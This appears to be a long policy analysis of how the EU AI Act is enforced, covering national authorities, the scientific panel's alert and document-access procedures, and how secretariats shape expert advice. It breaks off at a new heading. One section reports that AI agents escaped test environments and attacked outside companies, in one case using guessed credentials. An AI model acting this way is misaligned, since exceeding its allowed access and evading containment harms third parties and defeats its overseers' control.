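Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the certification bodies. Most missed the deadline, according to a count published on 17 June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
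|---|---|
| Both types of authority named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| None named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Large countries were not ahead of small ones in assigning regulatory roles. Of the five most populous, only Italy had finished, while Cyprus had done so by giving every role to its communications regulator.

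Other counts differ. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of its eight entries as awaiting a final national decision and omitted Denmark and Finland, although the Future of Life Institute cites laws already in force in both. Despite Denmark's law, the newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had not yet named a national supervisor, possibly because the existing law doesn't cover all the rules that had just started to apply.

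By September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had identified 72 bodies with a role under the Act, across 30 countries including Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. About two-thirds of the countries spread the work across existing regulators, such as those for finance, privacy or medicines. The study's count of 41 market surveillance authorities is probably too low, since Ireland alone has named 15.

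Spreading responsibility across existing regulators has advantages, since a medicines agency, for example, knows far more about hospital equipment than a new AI authority would. But BEREC's trouble with emergency services could recur, because a country's representative on the AI Board may have no power over the regulator that handles the case. In about ten countries, the telecoms regulator has, or is expected to get, a leading role. Those regulators already know one another from BEREC, so they may bring the AI Board useful contacts, along with BEREC's preference for flexible texts.

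There seems to be no public EU-wide figure for how many people work on AI in these authorities. The AI Office is small for its task. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 for its AI safety unit. At the Board's November meeting, governments were still reporting on how they were appointing market surveillance authorities.

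### How a national authority asks the scientific panel for help

An authority without its own machine-learning specialists can borrow some. Article 14 of the regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2025 to set up the panel lays down the procedure:

1. The market surveillance authority sends a request to the AI Office. It has to state the purpose, which must concern its work under the AI Act, and explain why the panel's help is necessary and proportionate.
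2. The AI Office assesses the request. It takes into account how much capacity the panel has and whether all member states can get effective access to experts.
3. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two other panel members to do the work. If it refuses, the Office must give the authority its reasons.

The AI Office has two weeks to process a request, counted from the day the request is complete. Suppose Malta's authority suspects that software in a call centre infers employees' emotions, which the Act generally bans in workplaces. It requests help on 1 March. On 10 March the AI Office asks for technical documents, and the authority supplies them on 24 March. The Office then has until 7 April to decide whether to help. Article 14 sets no time limit for the experts' advice and no consequence if the Office misses its deadline.

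Capacity could become a problem. If each case takes three experts and no expert works on two cases at once, 60 experts could handle 20 cases at a time, fewer than one per member state. The AI Office also needs them for its own work. The limit will matter more once the high-risk rules apply.

Payment is also unclear. The AI Act allows the EU to charge member states for the experts' help, but the 2025 regulation sets no fees. The regulation provides for paying rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office requests, but doesn't mention payment for tasks a national authority requests.

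### A help to small states, or a source of dependence?

A small country like Malta has good reason to use the central expert panel, because it can't employ a specialist in every kind of AI system and many of the best candidates would prefer to work for a university or a company. If larger countries are using up the panel's time, Malta can point to the requirement to consider access for all member states.

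The procedure may still favour authorities that already have some expertise, because an official has to know enough to describe the technical problem and show why outside help is needed. But a very well-staffed authority may struggle to prove that it needs help, so authorities with moderate expertise could benefit most.

The AI Office's control over access is more of a concern. A national authority may suspect that the fault lies in a general-purpose model that the AI Office supervises, and that the Office has missed it. The authority would then have to ask the Office for permission to consult the scientists. It could hire its own experts instead, but that is easier in Germany than in Malta. The regulation requires the Office to report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for information from companies, but not on requests from national authorities. The Board may therefore not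 notice if the Office refuses some countries more often than others.

Medicines regulation gives small agencies a better way to learn than Article 14 does, because their own staff can act as rapporteur for the whole EU. Under Article 14, the panel's members write the advice and the national authority receives it. An authority that can't check the reasoning has to take the advice on trust, and it will be no better prepared for the next case unless its own staff work alongside the experts. The regulation neither requires nor prevents such joint work.

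The experience of the securities regulators suggests that countries that start slowly can catch up when their officials help write the common rules. If that carries over to AI, a seat in one of the Board's working subgroups may help a small authority more in the long run than borrowed experts would, provided the authority can spare someone to attend.

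## What can the AI Act's scientific panel do, and what has it done?

The scientific panel works mainly for the AI Office and can warn it about a model without waiting for a request. It can also lend experts to national authorities. According to the public record, in its first six months the panel held two regular meetings and a special one, and contributed some of the questions that the Commission put to two American companies.

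### Sixty experts from 37 countries

The European Commission decides the panel's size after consulting the AI Board, and for the first term it filled all 60 places. It asked applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to be independent of every AI provider. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They act in a personal capacity and don't represent their countries. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

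Each of the 27 EU member states, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from these 30 countries.

On the European Commission's list, 49 of the panel's 60 members come from the 30 countries, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Every member state has at least one national on the panel, and seven (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have three each. Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who is among the best-known researchers in machine learning.

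This spread avoids one fault that Chatzopoulou and colleagues found in EFSA, whose panel on genetically modified crops had never included anyone from several of the countries that tended to vote against those crops. But Gehring and Krapohl argue that national seats helped the medicines agency because national regulators filled them and already knew the reasoning when their governments had to vote. Most members of the AI panel work at universities, and the rest work for independent research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. A Maltese academic on the panel has no duty to brief Malta's regulator, and confidentiality rules would limit what the academic could share.

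The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland and Nicolas Moës of Belgium.

### What the panel can do

The panel alerts the AI Office to systemic risks, advises it on how to classify and test models, and supports market surveillance authorities. A rapporteur and two contributors may do most of the work on any one subject. Members can also start work on their own initiative.

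| What members can do | Support they need | What follows | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a qualified alert | 31 of 60 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act | No clear duty to publish |
| Ask for a company's documents | A rapporteur, backed by 20 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks and must explain a refusal | The Office reports to the AI Board |
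| Hold a hearing with outside groups | Three members, through the chair | The secretariat organises it | Who took part, and the conclusions |
| Give an opinion or recommendation | Whatever the panel's own rules require | The Office has no deadline for a reply | The text, unless it would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests |

The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so experts who build the case for an alert on their own initiative do so unpaid. This gives members a reason to spend their limited time on questions the Office has already thought of, although a warning system is most useful for questions the Office has missed. Experts who are worried enough may still do the work unpaid, as academics already do with much of their reviewing.

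### From a suspicion to a decision

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

The first ground requires a specific danger from a specific model, so a general worry about the pace of AI development isn't enough. Evidence that a chatbot already on sale in Europe will plan and carry out an attack on a hospital's network could qualify. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" such a danger, not proof.

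The second ground can sometimes be established by a simple calculation. Suppose a company reports that training its model took 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and a panel member finds good evidence that it used twice the training data it reported. That would double the total to 1.8 × 10^25, and the law would presume that the model belongs in the class. An alert can also rest on other signs, such as the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

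A draft alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. The panel then votes, and the alert needs a simple majority of all the members, which is 31 votes however many take part. If 40 members vote and 30 are in favour, the alert fails. The panel can make the threshold easier to reach if its rules of procedure allow votes by silence, in which a member who doesn't reply counts as agreeing.

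The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, counted in the same way as for requests from national authorities. It can then start one or more of three measures:

- The Commission can demand documents or information from the company (Article 91).
- It can evaluate the model, which may include access to the source code (Article 92).
- It can require the company to change its practices, reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Article 93).

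The Office must inform the AI Board before starting any of these measures. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, in consultation with the panel's chair, to advise the Commission on the measure. They need not be the people who raised the alert.

If the Office takes none of the three measures, it closes the alert. It can do so because, under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts more strongly, as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, so a panel member whose alert the Office had closed would have a weak case for challenging that decision.

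An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as carrying systemic risk, but designation isn't among the three measures. Read literally, the 2025 regulation would require the Office to close an alert that led directly to designation, even though the panel would have got what it wanted. Counting closed alerts as failures could therefore be misleading.

### Nobody clearly has to publish a closed alert

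The 2025 regulation is more naturally read as not requiring anyone to publish an alert, whether the Office acts on it or closes it. The list of what the secretariat must publish includes "opinions or recommendations" that the panel gives in carrying out its tasks, but it does not mention alerts, which the regulation treats separately everywhere else. A lawyer could still argue that an alert counts as an opinion, because alerting the Office is one of the panel's tasks.

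The Office doesn't have to give reasons for closing an alert. It must give reasons when it refuses to lend experts to a national authority or to obtain documents for a rapporteur, which makes the omission here harder to justify. The Board must be told about an alert before the Office acts on it, but the regulation doesn't require this when the Office does nothing. Panel members can't make a closed alert public themselves, because they have signed declarations of confidentiality and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks them. A journalist could request a closed alert under the EU's general rules on access to documents, though the Commission might deny the request to protect commercial secrets.

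All this weakens the alert as a means of pressure. Officials may legally ignore an alert, but they have a reason to take it seriously, because a written warning from 31 scientists would badly embarrass the Commission if the model later caused the harm they described. The pressure is much lower if the warning never becomes public.

There are good arguments for some secrecy, since an alert may describe a security hole that attackers could use, or the evidence against a company may turn out to be weak. Publishing a short notice some months later, without the sensitive details, would address most of these concerns, and the regulation doesn't prevent it.

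### The panel came ten months late

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the following year, when providers of general-purpose models would already have legal duties but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. The call for experts ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*. The members took office on 1 June 2026, so the panel did not exist for the first ten of those twelve months and was just starting work in the last two.

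An alert in those months could have shown the Office which models to look at first, though it could not have led to a fine. At least one model warranted that attention. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking than earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute published thorough tests of its cyber capabilities within six days, according to an analysis by Farrell summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter. The institute had to rely on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tested. The EU had a law that could probably apply to the model if Anthropic meant to sell it there, but it had no scientific panel. Farrell recommends combining British technical expertise with EU powers, partly by strengthening the panel.

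### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using credentials it had guessed and treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The public learned of these breaches from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves.

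The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it first used them later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) describes formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protected models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

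Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies at first. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

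At a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the panel discussed the incidents, how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable.

The panel's one documented contribution to enforcement came after 9 October, when it "contributed questions" to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

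The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time. AI Office staff told members about their enforcement work and the subjects on which they needed scientific advice, and members could propose topics of their own. The afternoon went on defining the panel's first work in five areas:

- how to evaluate models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and risks from how people and institutions use AI
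- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what exactly to work on. The Commission has published no opinions or alerts from the panel. Its web page on the panel, updated on 5 November, lists none, and its account of the 23 November meeting doesn't mention any in preparation.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

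### Can the panel warn about a model that nobody has released?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, and the escapes happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. Virkkunen says the Act covers "the whole life cycle" of these models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

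The same doubt affects alerts. Both grounds for an alert in Article 90 refer to a general-purpose AI model, and the legal definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. On the narrow reading, the panel could not formally warn the Office about an unreleased model, however dangerous, and the most capable models spend months in that state. On the broad reading, a company that intends to sell a model in the EU already has duties while it trains and tests the model, so the panel could warn the Office before release.

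Scientists can help with part of that question, though they can't settle it. An escaped test version may be nearly identical to a model already on sale, with the same weights but weaker safeguards, or it may be a separate experiment. If the two are nearly identical, a breach in the laboratory is also evidence about a product that Europeans are using. A machine-learning researcher is better placed than a lawyer to tell which it is.

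### The AI Office's other experts

The Office has several other sources of technical advice, which makes the panel's effect harder to isolate. The Office relies most on its own staff. Stan counted 36 people in its evaluation unit in July, fewer than the panel's 60 members, but the members have other jobs. If each member gave two days a month, the panel would supply 120 working days a month, while 36 full-time staff would supply about 700.

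The staff also know things that the members don't, because they write the requests and read the replies. They sometimes inform the Office's advisers, as in November, when they presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. If this work could compromise a member's impartiality on a panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else. A member who evaluates a model for the Commission could get access to its weights and code, far more than colleagues writing a general opinion are likely to see. Any resulting influence would come from the member's work as an evaluator rather than from the panel, though outsiders might easily credit the panel with it.

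The Commission will need somebody to do such work. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories, including three think tanks and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to be able to verify those claims, for example on computing power and test results. The same objection applies to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies wrote the answers, however good the panel's questions were.

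A third group, independent academics, had probably influenced the Office before the panel existed. They chaired the working groups that wrote the July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code's safety chapter, companies should examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The panel's first areas of work cover the same four risks, plus evaluation methods and wider social risks.

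At least four of the panel's members (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) had chaired or vice-chaired those working groups. They may well have influenced AI companies' conduct more through the code than they have since through the panel. In Haas's terms, this looks a bit like an epistemic community whose members carry their diagnosis from one official body to the next. But the panel also includes lawyers, social scientists and engineers who had no leading role in the code, and there is no public evidence on how far they share that diagnosis.

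The Advisory Forum, which brings in interested parties, has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). On 16 November it elected one co-chair from a civil-society group and one from a Portuguese AI company, and discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. A body of that size, with companies and their critics in it, can tell the Office who would object to a measure and why, but it is less suited to judging whether a test result is sound.

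The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a standing group of EU ethics advisers, also advises the Commission, on request or on its own initiative. In November it published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on safety, security and human agency. The scientific panel has not published any advice on AI this autumn. The ethics group's task was easier in one respect, because general policy recommendations don't depend on confidential facts about a particular company's model.

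### What the panel has changed

As far as outsiders can tell, the panel did not cause the investigation. The AI Office sent its first requests in August, after the companies had disclosed the breaches, and the Commission credits the panel only with questions that came after 9 October. The panel already existed in August, so some members may have advised the Office informally, but nothing published suggests that they did.

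The case that the panel had influence therefore depends on the later questions, some of which probably didn't need a scientist. Any investigator would ask a company how often its models had escaped, whether anyone in the EU was affected and what it had changed since. Containment wasn't a new subject either. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the first requests already covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

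The question about models that are harder to monitor is more likely to have come from the panel. Asking it requires some technical knowledge, and the panel discussed the subject on 9 October, before the Commission asked the companies about it. The panel may have suggested the question, or AI Office staff may already have had it in mind and put the subject on the meeting's agenda for that reason. The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel, or how many.

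The evidence also comes from an interested party, since the main public source for the panel's contribution is the Commission's own news article. It appeared, with a group photograph, while critics were attacking the AI Office for slow and understaffed enforcement. These are signs of what Boswell calls legitimising use. But according to the article, the AI Office put the panel's questions into requests that the companies have to answer. Officials who only wanted to look well advised would not need to do that, so it points to some instrumental use as well.

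The panel probably changed the scope or wording of a few questions. Those changes could matter a good deal if one of the answers reveals a breach that the companies had not disclosed or becomes the basis for a fine, but they may also have no effect.

The absence of a published alert reveals little about how much influence the panel has. Members may have sent an alert that the Office closed, or drafted one that fell short of 31 votes. They may also have seen no point in an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic, because the most it could achieve at first was an investigation that the Office had already begun. In that last case, the system would be working as intended even without an alert.

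Google's incident would be a more revealing case. It resembles the other two, but the Commission's account of the later requests names only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the panel pressed the AI Office to question Google too and the Office did so, the panel would have changed a decision about whom to investigate. To check this, a researcher would need the Office's list of questions and companies as it stood on the morning of 9 October, before the panel met.

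## How do secretariats shape what experts say?

The AI Office decided how to use the scientific panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also provides the panel's secretariat, together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Secretariat staff don't vote on the experts' conclusions, but they can handle advice at every stage from the first question to the published text, and have some room to steer it at each one.

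### From the question to the published text

The secretariat for the Commission's ethics advisers turns general concerns into questions that experts can answer. It does this in a scoping stage, working with colleagues "to define exactly what is needed", according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism. The wording of a question can determine much of the answer. If officials ask whether a company monitors its AI agents as well as its competitors do, a panel may have to say yes even if its members think nobody monitors agents well enough.

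The rapporteur writes the first draft, so whoever chooses the rapporteur can influence what it says. A researcher who expects AI agents to escape human control will probably start from different studies than one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. There is little proof that staff exploit this choice. The closest case is one Jasanoff described, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for a friendlier committee on ozone.

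Drafting is easier to study because the drafts survive. Governments traditionally let the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention draft the decisions they adopt at their conferences. *Studying the role and influence of international environmental bureaucracies* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024) summarises research by Bernd Siebenhüner, which found that governments usually amended or rewrote the secretariat's drafts on contested matters but often passed technical ones with only minor changes. Staff may therefore have the most influence over text that looks too technical to argue about, although governments may have passed those drafts because they already agreed with them.

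Staff can also choose which facts to supply. Biermann's *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* describes how secretariats give negotiators, particularly those from small countries, information they lack, and can introduce their own view of the problem along with it. For instance, the staff of the UN desertification convention helped keep the concept of desertification prominent.

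An opinion that arrives after the decision can't change it, but deliberate delay is hard to prove because scientific work often runs late anyway. Officials can also ask experts to answer the same question again. Ossege (2015), in *Driven by Expertise and Insulation?*, describes how a committee of the chemicals agency ECHA assessed gallium arsenide, a material used in microelectronics. The original proposal put it in category 2, the mildest of three classes for cancer-causing substances. After a public consultation produced new evidence, the committee chose the most severe class, 1A. Manufacturers complained that they would have contributed differently if they had known this was possible. The Commission, worried about lawsuits, asked ECHA to assess the substance again.

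The committee then settled on the middle class, 1B. One member admitted to Ossege that this "sounds like a rotten compromise" but insisted that the committee had worked independently. Class 1B leads to similarly burdensome rules for manufacturers. The Commission, which was separate from ECHA and its staff, had asked for the second look. For the AI Act's scientific panel, the Commission is also the secretariat.

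Publication determines who can use the advice. Staff can widen the audience, as the Commission did with its brochures about the European Migration Network. Cases in which staff withheld advice are harder to find because the advice was not made public.

### Servants or managers?

*Managers of global change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009) collects nine in-depth case studies of international bureaucracies that work on the environment, and distinguishes three kinds of influence. Cognitive influence changes what people know or believe about a problem, normative influence shapes negotiations and the resulting rules, and executive influence helps countries carry out what they agreed.

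The secretariats differed a lot in their influence. The tiny secretariat of the ozone treaties was powerful, as were the economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The much larger climate secretariat was "in a straitjacket" because governments disagreed too strongly about climate policy to let it develop its own agenda. Looking back on the project, Biermann notes that governments allowed it more freedom after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009. Size therefore doesn't explain much, and a secretariat's influence can change with how much independence governments will tolerate.

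Christoph Knill and colleagues found that secretariats have several styles: some act as servants, while others behave more like entrepreneurs or advocates. The desertification secretariat, for example, was pivotal in setting up a permanent committee to review how countries carried out the convention, although most donor governments had not wanted one. Some researchers see secretariats mainly as servants. Rosemary Sandford wrote in 1994, before Knill's work, that they "exist to service the treaty parties".

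Jörgens and colleagues concede that concrete examples of influence are still fairly scarce. Secretariats do much of their work out of sight, and staff may present their own preferences as somebody else's. In *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?*, Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2021) reconstructed two cases in detail, one at the World Health Organization, but they chose cases where influence was most likely. Such research shows that secretariats can change outcomes, but not how often they do.

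### Staff and scientists in the EU agencies

Most of those secretariats serve diplomats, who can tell staff what their governments want. The EU agencies are a closer match for the AI panel because their staff work with scientists.

For the 2015 study, Ossege interviewed 39 people in and around EMA, EFSA and ECHA, including secretariat staff, committee members, Commission officials, campaigners and industry representatives. Ossege coded how independent the interviewees considered each agency and checked their answers against annual reports and outside evaluations. All but one thought the agencies' scientific work was highly autonomous. The exception saw industry influence in EFSA's work on genetically modified organisms, and two others worried that ECHA was too close to industry.

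Commission officials attend the agencies' committees as observers and rarely join the discussion. One ECHA interviewee could not remember them ever saying anything. According to Ossege, they stay quiet because the Commission handed much of its scientific expertise to the agencies and can no longer argue with them on technical points. Its officials mostly check that an opinion will stand up in court.

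But a committee can be safe from the Commission and still depend on its own secretariat. Ossege's book on the same three agencies treats their internal operation as a separate threat, and its third chapter opens with the relationship between secretariats and committees. The chapter's main finding supports the servant view. Dvorak (2018) reports in a review of the book, *Christoph Ossege, European Regulatory Agencies in EU Decision‐Making*, that the agencies' expertise is concentrated in the scientific committees, which also make most of the decisions. Experts from larger countries do more of the work. Ossege thinks this may help, since a large committee would struggle if everyone took an equal part.

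The agencies use procedure to protect themselves, especially when a subject is politically sensitive. An EMA interviewee told Ossege that the agency writes many of its own guidelines and takes extra care over "how conclusions of an assessment report are worded". Rules that an agency writes and interprets itself make it harder for companies to influence the outcome, but they can also produce odd results. EFSA once rejected the claim that water prevents dehydration because the applicant had described water loss in tissues as a risk factor, whereas EFSA considered it a measure of dehydration itself.

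Agency staff and committee members have an interest in describing their work as independent. Campaigners and industry lobbyists don't, so their broad agreement makes the finding more credible. But any of these groups might not notice that a secretariat had worded a question narrowly, because a well-chosen question rarely looks like an attempt to influence anyone.

### Why national officials defer to international staff

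If staff shape the advice, the people who receive it might trust it less. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, surveyed policy units in the ministries of 121 countries about nine international bureaucracies, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the OECD. The survey covered eight subjects in agriculture and finance, and 38% of those approached replied. Officials rated from 1 to 7 how far they recognised each body's expert authority.

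The IMF scored highest on average, but officials in different countries gave most of the organisations scores ranging from the lowest to the highest. Officials deferred most to bodies they thought were effective at solving global problems. Of the factors that had any effect, perceived objectivity mattered least, and perceived impartiality made no difference. Some evidence also suggests that officials defer more when their own country has less expertise.

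In *Policy recommendations of international bureaucracies*, Busch, Feil and colleagues also argue that advice has more influence when staff tailor it to the country receiving it. They tested the idea on 15 bureaucracies.

On this evidence, the AI panel could have authority with national regulators if its advice helps them with their own cases, even though the AI Office runs the panel's secretariat. I would be cautious about drawing a stronger conclusion.

 

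Officials who already rely on an organisation may rate its results more generously, and considering advice does not mean following it. Farm and finance ministries may also judge advisers differently from AI regulators. Most importantly, the survey did not ask campaigners or voters, who have caused EFSA more trouble than most national regulators have over its supposed closeness to industry.

### The panel's rules give its secretariat a veto

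Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, the scientific panel adopts its rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members, but only "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat". The 60 members can therefore reject the secretariat's text but can't adopt their own. They must review the rules at least every two years, again with the secretariat's agreement.

These rules cover voting, how the panel carries out its tasks, and members' deadlines. For example, members would need the secretariat's consent for a rule that counts silence as support for a qualified alert. The secretariat also monitors whether members follow the rules and manages their conflicts of interest. The regulation requires the rules to be public, but the European Commission's web page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention any. The panel may not have adopted them by then.

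The regulation is inconsistent about who picks the rapporteur. Article 7 gives the choice to the Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair. Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and a recital assigns the choice to the chair and the secretariat together. The same officials may well make the choice under all three versions, since the AI Office is part of both the Commission and the secretariat. But the recital gives the chair a share in the decision, while Article 7 only requires the Commission to ask for the chair's view. Panel members can say which tasks interest them.

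The AI Office also strongly influences the choice of subjects. In November, it invited members to propose topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission. Members can start work on their own initiative without the Office's permission, but they may need its help to complete it.

### Twenty members to ask, three to read the answer

Suppose the panel wants to know whether a company could have detected an escape by one of its models sooner, and the answer depends on unpublished test logs. Articles 15 to 17 of the regulation set out how the panel can try to get them:

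1. At least a third of the members, 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
2. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without the logs and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
3. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets, with the same two-week deadline as for alerts, and must explain a refusal.
4. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then asks the company for the logs.
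5. The rapporteur promises to use the logs only for the stated purpose and explains how to keep them safe. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
6. The rapporteur and the two contributors get access for a limited time.

Only an officially appointed rapporteur can request a company's documents. Read literally, this rule means that members who start an investigation on their own initiative can't request them unless the Commission or the secretariat first appoints one of the members as rapporteur. Whoever appoints the rapporteur therefore also decides whether an inquiry can go beyond public information.

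The other 57 members never see the logs. If the three readers conclude that the model is dangerous and propose an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes they need must come from those members, who would have to defer to the three as experts, much as ministers normally defer to a panel. They could still question the method and ask how confident the readers are, but they couldn't check whether the readers had missed something.

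### Should a regulator run its advisers' secretariat?

The objection to this arrangement is that the AI Office helps decide what the panel studies, who writes the draft, which documents they read and what the public sees, even though the Office may itself have missed a dangerous model. The Commission also decides whether to renew members' two-year terms. This could affect the advice even if officials have no bad intentions, because busy staff will naturally give priority to questions that help with cases they are already handling.

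In the agencies that Ossege studied, Commission officials kept quiet in committees because they knew less than the scientists. The panel lacks that protection because the AI Office has its own technical specialists and can read company files that most panel members can't. The Office can therefore contest a technical conclusion on technical grounds, which may improve the advice or weaken it.

EFSA's panels work at a greater distance from the Commission, largely because of the General Food Law.

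| | AI Act's scientific panel | EFSA's scientific panels |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the secretariat | The Commission | EFSA, a separate agency |
| Who acts on the advice | Mainly the AI Office, part of the Commission | The Commission, with national governments voting on many drafts |
| Who controls the rules of procedure | The secretariat proposes them; the panel adopts them | EFSA's management board |
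| Role of Commission officials in meetings | They provide the secretariat | They may attend, but must not try to influence the discussion |
| Dissenting opinions | The regulation doesn't mention them | EFSA must publish them |

EFSA's scientists don't fully control their own procedures either. The Commission also words many of their questions, although EFSA can propose changes to an unclear one. The main difference is that EFSA's staff don't work for the department that will use the opinion. EFSA also opens some panel meetings to the public. *177th Plenary meeting of the AHAW Panel*, a notice for its animal health and welfare panel, invites observers and offers agendas and minutes. For the AI panel, the Commission has described meetings in short news articles.

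Security and speed are good reasons not to copy EFSA in everything. Test logs may show how to disable a model's safeguards, so their readers need vetting, and three people are much easier to vet than 60 part-time experts with jobs in many countries. An AI model would be obsolete before an assessment as slow as EFSA's on bisphenol A was finished. The AI panel's questions went into formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic within seven weeks of its October meeting. A separate agency would probably have needed longer than that to agree on the assignment alone.

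Close contact can also make advice more useful. On Boswell's account, officials who help choose a topic are more likely to want the answer in order to solve a problem. Scientists working without them might write an excellent report on a risk that the AI Act gives the Office no power to address.

These arguments justify limiting who reads a company's files and letting enforcement staff explain what they need. They don't justify giving the secretariat a veto over the panel's voting rules, or letting the AI Office alone judge a request that might expose its own mistake. The Office's reports to the AI Board give national governments a chance to object, but the regulation doesn't require the Office to publish its refusals.

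The Joint Research Centre could take over some of this work without a new agency. It is also part of the Commission, but it doesn't investigate AI companies, and the regulation doesn't specify how it and the AI Office should divide the secretariat's tasks. The Commission could let the Centre's staff scope and draft any opinion that concerns the Office's performance. The decision on access to documents would be harder to transfer, because Article 16 assigns it specifically to the AI Office.

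## How do independence rules and courts affect the weight of advice?

The AI Office decides how much of the scientific panel's work to use. But a company harmed by a Commission decision can sue, and the judges may examine how officials treated the scientific advice and who gave it.

### Officials need reasons as good as the scientists'

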